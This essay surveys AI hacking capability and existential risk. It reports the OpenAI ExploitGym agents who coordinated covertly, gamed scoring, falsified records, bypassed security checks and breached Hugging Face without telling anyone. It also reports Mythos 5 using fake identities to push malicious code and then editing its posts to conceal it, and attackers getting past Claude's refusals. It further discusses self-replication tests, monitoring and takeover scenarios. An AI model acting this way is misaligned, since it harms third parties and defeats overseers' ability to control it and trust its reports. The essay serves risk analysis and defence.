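The NCSC responded on the day AISI published. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

Haigh says the test results are not proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine. They also provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reports that, based on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He recommends that organisations treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

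Both claims can be true, because one is about the best-defended organisations and the other is about the worst-defended. An attacker who can choose targets will choose the worst-defended. But the best-defended may matter more for existential risk, because they presumably include those who guard nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and the most advanced AI models.

Haigh's advice is mostly familiar. He advises organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install updates within hours rather than days, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups. He says the tools for defending against attacks by AI already exist and only the urgency is new. This gives some support to the view that hacking by AI is an ordinary security problem, but organisations have had much of this advice for years and many have not followed it.

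Defenders may not have long to catch up. Haigh cites AISI's finding that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months, and he expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's in 2027. With that lag, the first would appear between January and March 2027 if counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, or between March and May if counted from GPT-6.2 Astra's in November.

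The forecast could be wrong, because the lag measured across past releases may not hold for the next one, and developers of open-weight models could withhold a model they consider too dangerous. Governments are at least monitoring the risk. In July 2026, according to NIST, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time.

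If Haigh is right, the caveat about safeguards will soon matter much less. AISI had to obtain a special version of Astra to test it without protections. Attackers wouldn't need one with an open-weight model, and any of them with enough computing power to run it could work under the conditions of Zero Energy. Until then, the companies that control the strongest models can give defenders a head start by letting them use the models to search their own systems for flaws before attackers have the same help.

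## What AI agents have done to real computer systems

AI agents have also attacked computers that were not set up as test targets. In some cases, people chose the victims and had agents do most of the work, which shows how hacking ability adds to the risk of misuse. In other cases, nobody had ordered an attack. Those cases are relevant to loss of control because they are evidence about what agents tend to do as well as what they can do.

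### Attacks that people directed

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group's members chose the targets, built a harness around Claude Code and got past Claude's refusals. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from searching to attacking.

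Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable and that it polices them well. Outside researchers questioned the 80% to 90% figure and complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for them to check. The figure is also hard to interpret because scanning a network takes thousands of commands, while choosing the target takes one decision. An agent can therefore do nearly all the work even if people make most of the important choices.

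The security company Gambit investigated breaches of nine Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. It concluded that an unknown attacker had used Claude to find weaknesses and write attack programs, and had taken about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Among the supposed victims, Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state government of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken in. If Gambit is right, this attacker did more measurable damage than all the break-ins that AI agents carried out without being told to.

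AI-assisted attacks seem to be getting more common. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports an operation against Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 and a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks seen by the NCSC since September. Organisations in several sectors told the agency about attackers who connect a model to ordinary hacking tools. Some of these attacks took services offline or gave the attackers a foothold.

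The NCSC also said that the weaknesses were not new, and that the tools did not let attackers do anything ordinary attackers could not. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. This supports the view that AI hacking is mainly a familiar security problem, at least for the attacks people have noticed so far. But when attacks cost less, attackers can target organisations that were never worth a skilled person's time.

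The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, may be another example. The department detected it on the night of 26 November and took several services offline, but kept making payments. It called the incident an attempt to gain unauthorised access and found no evidence that anyone had obtained personal details, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026).

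On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. He was also using the incident to argue for human control of AI. Although the attack is confirmed, AI's role in it remains unconfirmed. The government has not named the tools, methods or culprits, and IBTimes UK warns against treating its assessment as a completed forensic finding.

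### How the Hugging Face break-in began

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it in July 2026 were taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, in which a model must attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents.

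The two detailed accounts are OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

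OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it agreed on the questions with them in advance and could remove unpublished information from their text. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

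About 95% of the attackers ran on the other model, an unreleased one that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The trouble began during training in May, when an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on a shared internal server asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden, and an OpenAI team had noticed both the notes and the internet access.

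OpenAI had several more chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it could continue. A week later the agents made so many requests that the server went down. Investigators found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability used in the takeover, set up a new server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The managers in charge of incident response still did not understand that agents were sending one another messages, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others.

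### From a cheating problem to an attack

On 8 July one agent concluded that its task was impossible, as many were. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. The agent found a new way to leave messages on the shared server and asked for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in and worked out how ExploitGym generated its answers.

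Any of the agents could now have submitted a correct answer and received a perfect score. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a second check of their transcripts would reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next several days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI was not running.

One agent with a large computing budget coordinated much of this work and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, and others tried to tamper with the scoring or the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests of the technique. Agents that were running out of budget, or were unlikely to pass anyway, agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results would help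 the other agents.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on the site, that might show how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login details and shared them. Early on 11 July the same agent extracted private data from one of the company's servers, and that afternoon another agent began running its own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers, according to OpenAI.

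About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Three days later, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The company did not know whose system it was and had reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

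OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face only because agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in its test environment gained control of part of the company's research computing and set off an alarm. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model and regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and realised what had happened.

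### What the attack shows about ability

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and collected login details for several of its internal services. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a statement that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appear to be related to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models or datasets that other developers rely on.

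This harm was limited more by the agents' goals than by their abilities. One agent noted that it had a key that could restart or delete the company's working servers. It wrote that using the key would raise serious ethical problems and left the servers alone, but it kept exploring with stolen login details. Most of the others were looking for information about a test and had no reason to destroy anything. Agents with the same access and a destructive goal could have done far more damage.

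Tests on cyber ranges leave open whether models' hacking skill carries over to real networks, and this case shows that it does for at least some. Hugging Face was a working company, and no tester had built or weakened its systems. With nobody guiding them, the agents found flaws that neither Hugging Face nor the suppliers of OpenAI's server software had known about.

The attack also required resources that few attackers have. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets that let them work for days, and many attempts failed. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. It is less clear whether the agents could have stayed hidden. Hugging Face caught them within days, but they had made little effort to escape human notice and rarely wrote about doing so. They did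 often work around automatic security checks that blocked their next step.

### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models did not know they were hacking and were just completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's investigation told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts, which the outside investigators had only started to examine at the time, support the employee's statement better than Fortune's claim that the models did not know they were hacking.

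Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. In the transcripts they checked for this, no agent concluded that attacking it was a permitted part of the test. One agent acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its own task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. At most six agents considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, but none did. Some wrote that they had no way to report it, though they had not looked for one.

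A few agents behaved better. One called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a private dataset because it regarded this as manipulating a real person, and the agent that had suggested the email dropped the idea. But such objections rarely changed what the group did.

The two official accounts differ slightly on motive. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to find the answers online. Wijk and colleagues used an AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and nobody checked the results in detail. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents; an agent could have more than one motive. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they had a longer-term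 aim.

### Other break-ins nobody ordered

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. It reported on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, though most did less harm than the Hugging Face attack.

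AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models, which the institute carried out in late July to compare two cyber ranges. It had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which OpenAI's had refused to do. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%).

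In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems, and the institute ended every run within an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

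AISI accepts part of the blame. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet, as Out-Law, a legal news service, points out. A faulty prompt also led some agents to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution. However, Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed. AISI cannot yet say when the model treated its targets as real people and when it treated them as part of an exercise.

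AISI has since measured the same tendency in a simulation, where agents could not hurt anyone. In September it reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its hacking filters off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The nearly fivefold difference in completed attacks could reflect Astra's greater skill, a greater willingness to break the rules, or both. Astra is a much better hacker, so the same difference could appear even if both models started such attacks equally often. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for fixing the problem through training, though it matters little to someone worried about the consequences.

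### How much the conditions mattered

The rates above come from tests that made misbehaviour more likely, and OpenAI's investigation gives some idea of how much. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By that measure, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

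OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task while it works on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the harness and instructions that OpenAI's customers get could cut this rate by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky commands before they run would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tried it on.

These figures come from the company whose agents caused the incident. They describe the model's behaviour under good supervision, which the agents in July didn't have. AI companies will keep running their strongest models with fewer protections than customers get, partly because they need to find out what the models can do. The highest rates are therefore likely to occur inside the companies rather than in the products the public uses. Impossible tasks are also common in ordinary work, usually because a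 manager has overlooked something.

### Warning shots or trained behaviour

Many people who worry about loss of control see these cases as *warning shots*, small failures that show how a large one could happen. The agents bypassed limits on their access, cooperated with agents they had been separated from, tampered with records and continued after noting that their actions were not allowed. OpenAI itself calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the tasks. AISI says its own incident, despite the caveats, shows a trend that needs immediate attention.

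Others object to headlines that call the agents "rogue". In August 2026 the Financial Times reported the argument that the word is wrong because the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do. Unlike a rogue employee, who abandons the employer's goals for private ones, the agents kept pursuing the score they had been given.

OpenAI's findings about training support this objection. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent had to set the time on a post in a practice social network that offered no way to do so. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of this kind became more frequent during one of the training runs that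 produced the main model in the attack. The most serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also increased.

The word also affects who gets the blame. Schneier, a security expert, asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program by the graduate student Robert Morris that spread across the early internet in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. A court convicted Morris under that act, although he had not meant to cause the damage. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Willison describes the British incident as AISI accidentally attacking other organisations, which also treats the people running the agents as responsible.

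The objection is right about the cause and about responsibility, but it does little to reduce the concern. The long-standing worry about loss of control is that training will produce a system that pursues its goal by means nobody wanted, which doesn't require the system to rebel against its training. That is a fair description of what happened when OpenAI rewarded agents for solving tasks and they attacked a stranger's computers. An ordinary training process caused the attack, and every AI company uses something similar, so there is more reason to expect another than if it had been a freak event.

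The same fact gives some reason for hope, because a company can change how it trains its models. The drop in sandbox violations from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 may be an example.

The objection does undermine the stronger claim that agents already seek power or survival for their own sake. The agents in July collected passwords and administrator privileges, but mostly to pass ExploitGym, and many gave up their own runs to help others. Wijk and colleagues quote the reasoning of several agents after Hugging Face cut them off. Some assumed that a service had failed and waited, and another told the board that its login no longer worked.

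A third reaction was suspicion, and Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful products. That is hard to believe of the largest incident, because Hugging Face discovered and announced the attack before anyone knew that OpenAI was behind it, and OpenAI's report mostly describes the company's own mistakes.

### How the attacks ended

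In all these cases, people stopped the attacks or the agents' runs ended first. Anthropic banned the accounts that GTG-1002 had used. Hugging Face detected its intruders largely with its own AI tools, which is some evidence that defenders can benefit from the same progress. But the sudden end of so many runs on 12 July did most to slow that attack, and no one had planned it. AISI says that in several of its cases the agents nearly succeeded, and that the outcome depended on alert people, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

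The speed of the response varied greatly. AISI took about three days to notice that its agents were misbehaving and an hour to stop them. OpenAI did not connect its tests with the attack until 20 July, twelve days after agents in the July tests reached the internet and weeks after the missed signals of May and June. Its staff then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The company reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another copy still in use.

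The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so the company could end the attack by stopping its tests. The agents had sent commands and stored files elsewhere, but neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators reported a model copying itself to a machine the company could not switch off.

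## What stands between hacking and an existential catastrophe

The most destructive cyberattack on record began on 27 June 2017, when Russian military hackers spread a program called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It permanently scrambled the data on each computer it reached and soon infected multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

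Maersk, which handled nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping, lost almost all of its computer network. Its staff rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days, and the company put its losses at up to $300 million. By luck, a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana before the attack, so a server there still had an intact copy of the records that controlled who could log in. Every other copy was lost.

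On 23 December 2015, Russian hackers took over the controls of three regional power companies in Ukraine and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, which took between one and six hours. A second attack, in December 2016, cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour.

None of these attacks came close to threatening civilisation. In 2017 the world economy produced about $10 billion of goods and services an hour. Victims recovered fairly quickly because the attackers had mostly damaged data and settings, which people can restore, and because most of the world was unharmed and could supply new computers and skilled help. Ukraine's engineers also still knew how to run their grid by hand.

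The attackers wanted to hurt Ukraine, and much of the damage elsewhere was probably a side effect. Their attacks are therefore weak evidence about how much harm a more capable attacker could do if it tried to cause as much as possible.

### Five conditions

For hacking by an AI system to end in human extinction, five other conditions would probably have to hold:

1. *Scale.* The attack would have to reach most of the world, faster than people could respond.
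2. *Persistence.* It would have to continue while capable people tried to stop it.
3. *Physical effect.* It would have to harm people, or the things they need to live, as well as data.
4. *Independence from human upkeep.* The system would have to keep its own computers and power supply running after the people who maintain them had died or stopped cooperating.
5. *Irreversibility.* The survivors, if there were any, would have to be unable to rebuild.

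Some routes to an existential catastrophe require fewer AI capabilities. A dictator who used AI to stay in power forever could order people to maintain the machines. Terrorists who wanted to kill everyone might not care whether their AI system kept running afterwards.

### Scale and persistence

AI agents can already attack dozens of targets at once. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic caught using swarms of agents against about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided each job among the others, and together they found more than a dozen unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. But NotPetya, which involved no AI, reached far more organisations. Nobody has tested whether agents could coordinate an attack on thousands of well-defended organisations, and it is hard to see how anyone could run such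 a test safely.

The evidence on persistence comes mostly from tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. If it could, its developer could no longer stop it by switching off one data centre. RepliBench, a set of such tests that AISI published in 2025, breaks the task into four parts: getting money and computing power, copying out the model's parameters, installing them on a new machine, and staying there.

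According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control are improving. The success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But the tests took place in controlled, simplified settings, and success at the separate parts of self-replication does not guarantee success at the whole. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of the four parts would pass all of them only about 13% of the time.

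Making one copy would not be enough either. As with an infectious disease, whether the copies spread or die out depends on R, the average number of new copies each one makes before somebody shuts it down. If R is 0.5, ten escaped copies will lead to about ten more in total before the last one is shut down. If R is 1.5, each generation will be 50% larger than the one before. AISI's tests do not measure R, which depends on how hard people look for the copies as well as on the model's abilities.

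A frontier model is also harder to hide than an ordinary computer virus, which can run on almost any machine. The model needs specialised processors that use a lot of electricity, which their owners pay for. Running on rented or stolen cloud accounts would hide the model only until someone noticed the charges.

An agent might learn a lot about the people looking for it, though. In April 2026 AISI reported on an open-source agent it had sandboxed on its research platform. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

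Tests have covered only the easier part of this condition. There is still no evidence that a model can hold out for long against people who know it is there. Nobody was defending the Zero Energy range when the Astra models took it over, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face lost their access within days.

### Physical effect

Attacks that damage machinery are much rarer than attacks that steal data, and the main reason seems to be that few attackers have the expertise. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers about forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky recorded in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary theft and extortion. In one exception, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors of an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week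 rebuilding the system. A program designed to sabotage Israeli water plants did nothing because a coding error made it delete itself.

Getting access is often the easy part. Since at least March 2026, hackers who American officials believe are linked to Iran have reached industrial controllers in US water and energy facilities without needing to exploit any flaw. They changed the readings on the operators' screens.

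AI could make the expertise less scarce. During the breaches of Mexican government agencies that Gambit investigated, the attacker got into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey and told Claude to explore it. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude identified a server that connected the offices to the industrial equipment as a valuable target and studied the manufacturer's documentation. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. Claude then tried a long list of passwords, but none worked, and Dragos found no sign that anyone reached the equipment.

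Help Net Security argues that these attacks have been rare because few attackers have the knowledge that recognising such a server provides. Dragos, more cautiously, says current models make industrial systems easier for intruders to notice but offer no new ability to attack them. It also says it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure on its own in any real attack. Dragos seems closer to the evidence, since an intruder can know which server matters without knowing how to wreck the plant behind it. The company also sells industrial security, so it has little reason to play down the danger.

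Newer models may know more about the plant. Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial cyber range, takes seven steps to complete. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released up to February 2026, the most recent models completed only 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and no run got beyond three. By May, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all seven steps in 3 runs in 10.

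AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes its cyber ranges at the time as small, undefended networks in which the model already has a foothold, and says the results do not show how well the models would do against defended real-world systems. A simulation also leaves out some of a real plant's protections, such as mechanical safety valves that no software can override.

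In a larger study, the security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against simulated water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best open-weight model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But Frenos gave the models the information they worked from, and some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. The company says its study does not show that AI can choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

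Physical attacks are also hard to repeat on a large scale. A flaw in Windows is the same on millions of computers, but water plants differ in equipment and layout, so an attacker who had learned to damage one would have to learn much of it again for the next. AI agents could study many plants at once, but nobody knows how well they would do it. No AI agent acting on its own is publicly known to have caused lasting physical damage by hacking.

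### Biology as another route

Many people worry more about AI's help with biology than about its hacking, partly because an attacker using a pathogen would not need a new plan for every city. The best direct evidence on whether AI helps is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026). They asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out a series of tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group.

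The models made no measurable difference to how many people finished. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues also used mid-2025 models, which are now several generations old. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

Tests of knowledge are more worrying than this trial. AISI reports that models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping to solve problems in laboratory experiments. Both findings can be right, because a novice may be unable to follow good advice. The trial is therefore more reassuring about beginners than about trained biologists, who could put better advice to use.

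### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues asked only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try. They expected to find no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

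| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
| Engineered pathogens | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Ordinary global warming | No | People could move, if necessary to the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in enough quantity | Someone would have to make hundreds of megatons without inspectors noticing |

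In every row, the difficulty is eliminating the last few survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments where people live, leave the rest unable to feed themselves or have children, and happen before people learned enough about the threat to respond.

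Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- *The goal of causing extinction.* The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to pass a test, and no known agent has formed a plan to kill everyone. A person could supply the goal, however.
- *Control of the physical systems involved*, such as weapons or chemical factories. The tests on industrial ranges are a small step towards this, and nothing shows that a model could take over the best-protected facilities.
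- *The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.* Mythos 5 tried this on a small scale during AISI's tests, when it used false identities on a software maintainer, and failed.
- *The ability to carry on without people.* AI systems still depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, so an attack that brought society down would probably bring the data centres down as well.

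There is no evidence for the fourth of the five conditions above. Robots would have to improve greatly before machines could mine, manufacture and repair everything they run on. An AI system that was trying to survive would have a strong reason to keep people alive until then.

Vermeer nevertheless does not rule out extinction. He thinks it would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident, but he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI system with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. He calls it "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone. He opposes shutting down AI development because people care about its benefits. Instead, he recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the worst greenhouse gases, better disease surveillance and more research on AI safety.

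Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that RAND's study is wrong about which step would be difficult. Once an AI system controlled humanity, it could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and this would not require advanced technology. The AI could also take its time, because people would probably never regain control.

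This reply is a fair criticism of the search for a single weapon that could kill everyone. It also weakens the condition about upkeep, since an AI system that controlled people could make them do the maintenance. But it assumes that the system has already taken control, and the evidence from hacking only weakly supports that step. If a system did take control and keep it, that would already be an existential catastrophe by the definition used here, even if no one died afterwards.

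RAND's question was narrower than the one about existential catastrophe, because it excluded permanent tyranny and the permanent collapse of civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that some researchers have argued that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. Past societies that collapsed had successors, which is somewhat reassuring, but none of them was a worldwide industrial civilisation.

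### Whether capability brings power

Even if the missing abilities keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor, the two Princeton computer scientists, would object that capability is not the same as power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people should worry about how much a system can change in the world, which depends largely on what people let it control. A company can limit an agent's permissions, monitor it and cut it off automatically when it misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly through the activities where mistakes do the most harm, because of laws and ordinary caution.

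Their other main point is that defenders get the same tools as attackers. A software company can use a model to search its code for flaws before releasing a program, while attackers have to wait until the program is out.

Later events give this argument some support. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a coalition of 12 large technology companies so they could fix flaws before attackers found them, according to POWER magazine's *Project Glasswing*. One member, Amazon Web Services, said AI had cut the time its engineers spent analysing security logs from about six hours to seven minutes. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

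The US Department of Energy is paying for similar work on the electricity grid. It says one system it developed with Sandia National Laboratories detects and locates cyber threats with 95% accuracy (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*). Most of these figures come from the organisations that built or sell the tools, but defenders are clearly using them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later work also fits their position. The agents in their July study with Kirgis could do the engineering but lacked judgement, which an agent would need in order to gain lasting power.

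Hacking, however, blurs the distinction between capability and power. Most skills give a machine no more access than people choose to grant it. A chess program controls only its own pieces, however strong it becomes. Hacking is the skill of gaining access that nobody granted, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. So the better a system is at hacking, the less its power depends on what people allow.

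A weaker version of the objection is still persuasive. The July agents gained power over some computers for a few days, but not over the people who ran those computers, who locked the agents out.

Attackers can also gain more than defenders from the same tools, because finding a flaw helps an attacker immediately, whereas a defender still has to write a repair, test it and install it everywhere. According to figures POWER magazine cites from Palo Alto Networks, another security company, the fastest AI-assisted attacks now go from first access to stolen data in 25 minutes, while the average company takes days to notice an intruder. Many electricity companies need several days to install an update, and some of their control systems are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for large software companies than for a small water utility that runs old equipment and has no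 security staff.

### Simultaneous attacks and shared software

Companies have recovered from past cyberattacks partly because the rest of the world was still working. In 2017, Maersk could buy new computers and fly in experts. If thousands of large companies lost their networks in the same week, they would all need the same experts and equipment, and the experts' own computers might not work. Recovery times could then rise much faster than the number of victims. Physical damage would slow recovery further, because manufacturers build the largest electrical transformers to order and can take years to deliver them.

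Money would not be much of an obstacle to such an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 100,000 similar runs would cost about $17 million. Getting enough processors to run the agents at the same time and keeping the preparations secret would be harder. Any early victim might discover the method and warn the others, so an attacker would have to strike everywhere at once or use many different methods.

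Shared software would make a simultaneous attack easier, because a serious flaw in a widely used program exposes everyone who depends on it. POWER magazine reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls use.

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. Nearly all the computers were working again within about ten days. The outage shows how quickly one mistake can spread through shared software, and how quickly people can recover when they know the cause and nobody is trying to prevent the repairs, as an attacker would.

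Shared software also helps defenders, since one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Simultaneous attacks and common flaws are still good reasons to expect a much worse disaster than NotPetya. They bear on the condition of scale and would slow recovery, but they do not show that recovery would be impossible.

### Gradual collapse and risk factors

All this assumes that AI would cause a catastrophe by itself, in one identifiable series of events. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that researchers have focused on such *decisive* catastrophes and neglected the *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions leave society too weak to survive a final shock.

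She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. By then, fake evidence has made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI systems then attack power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots break out among people who no longer trust their governments. Countries are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

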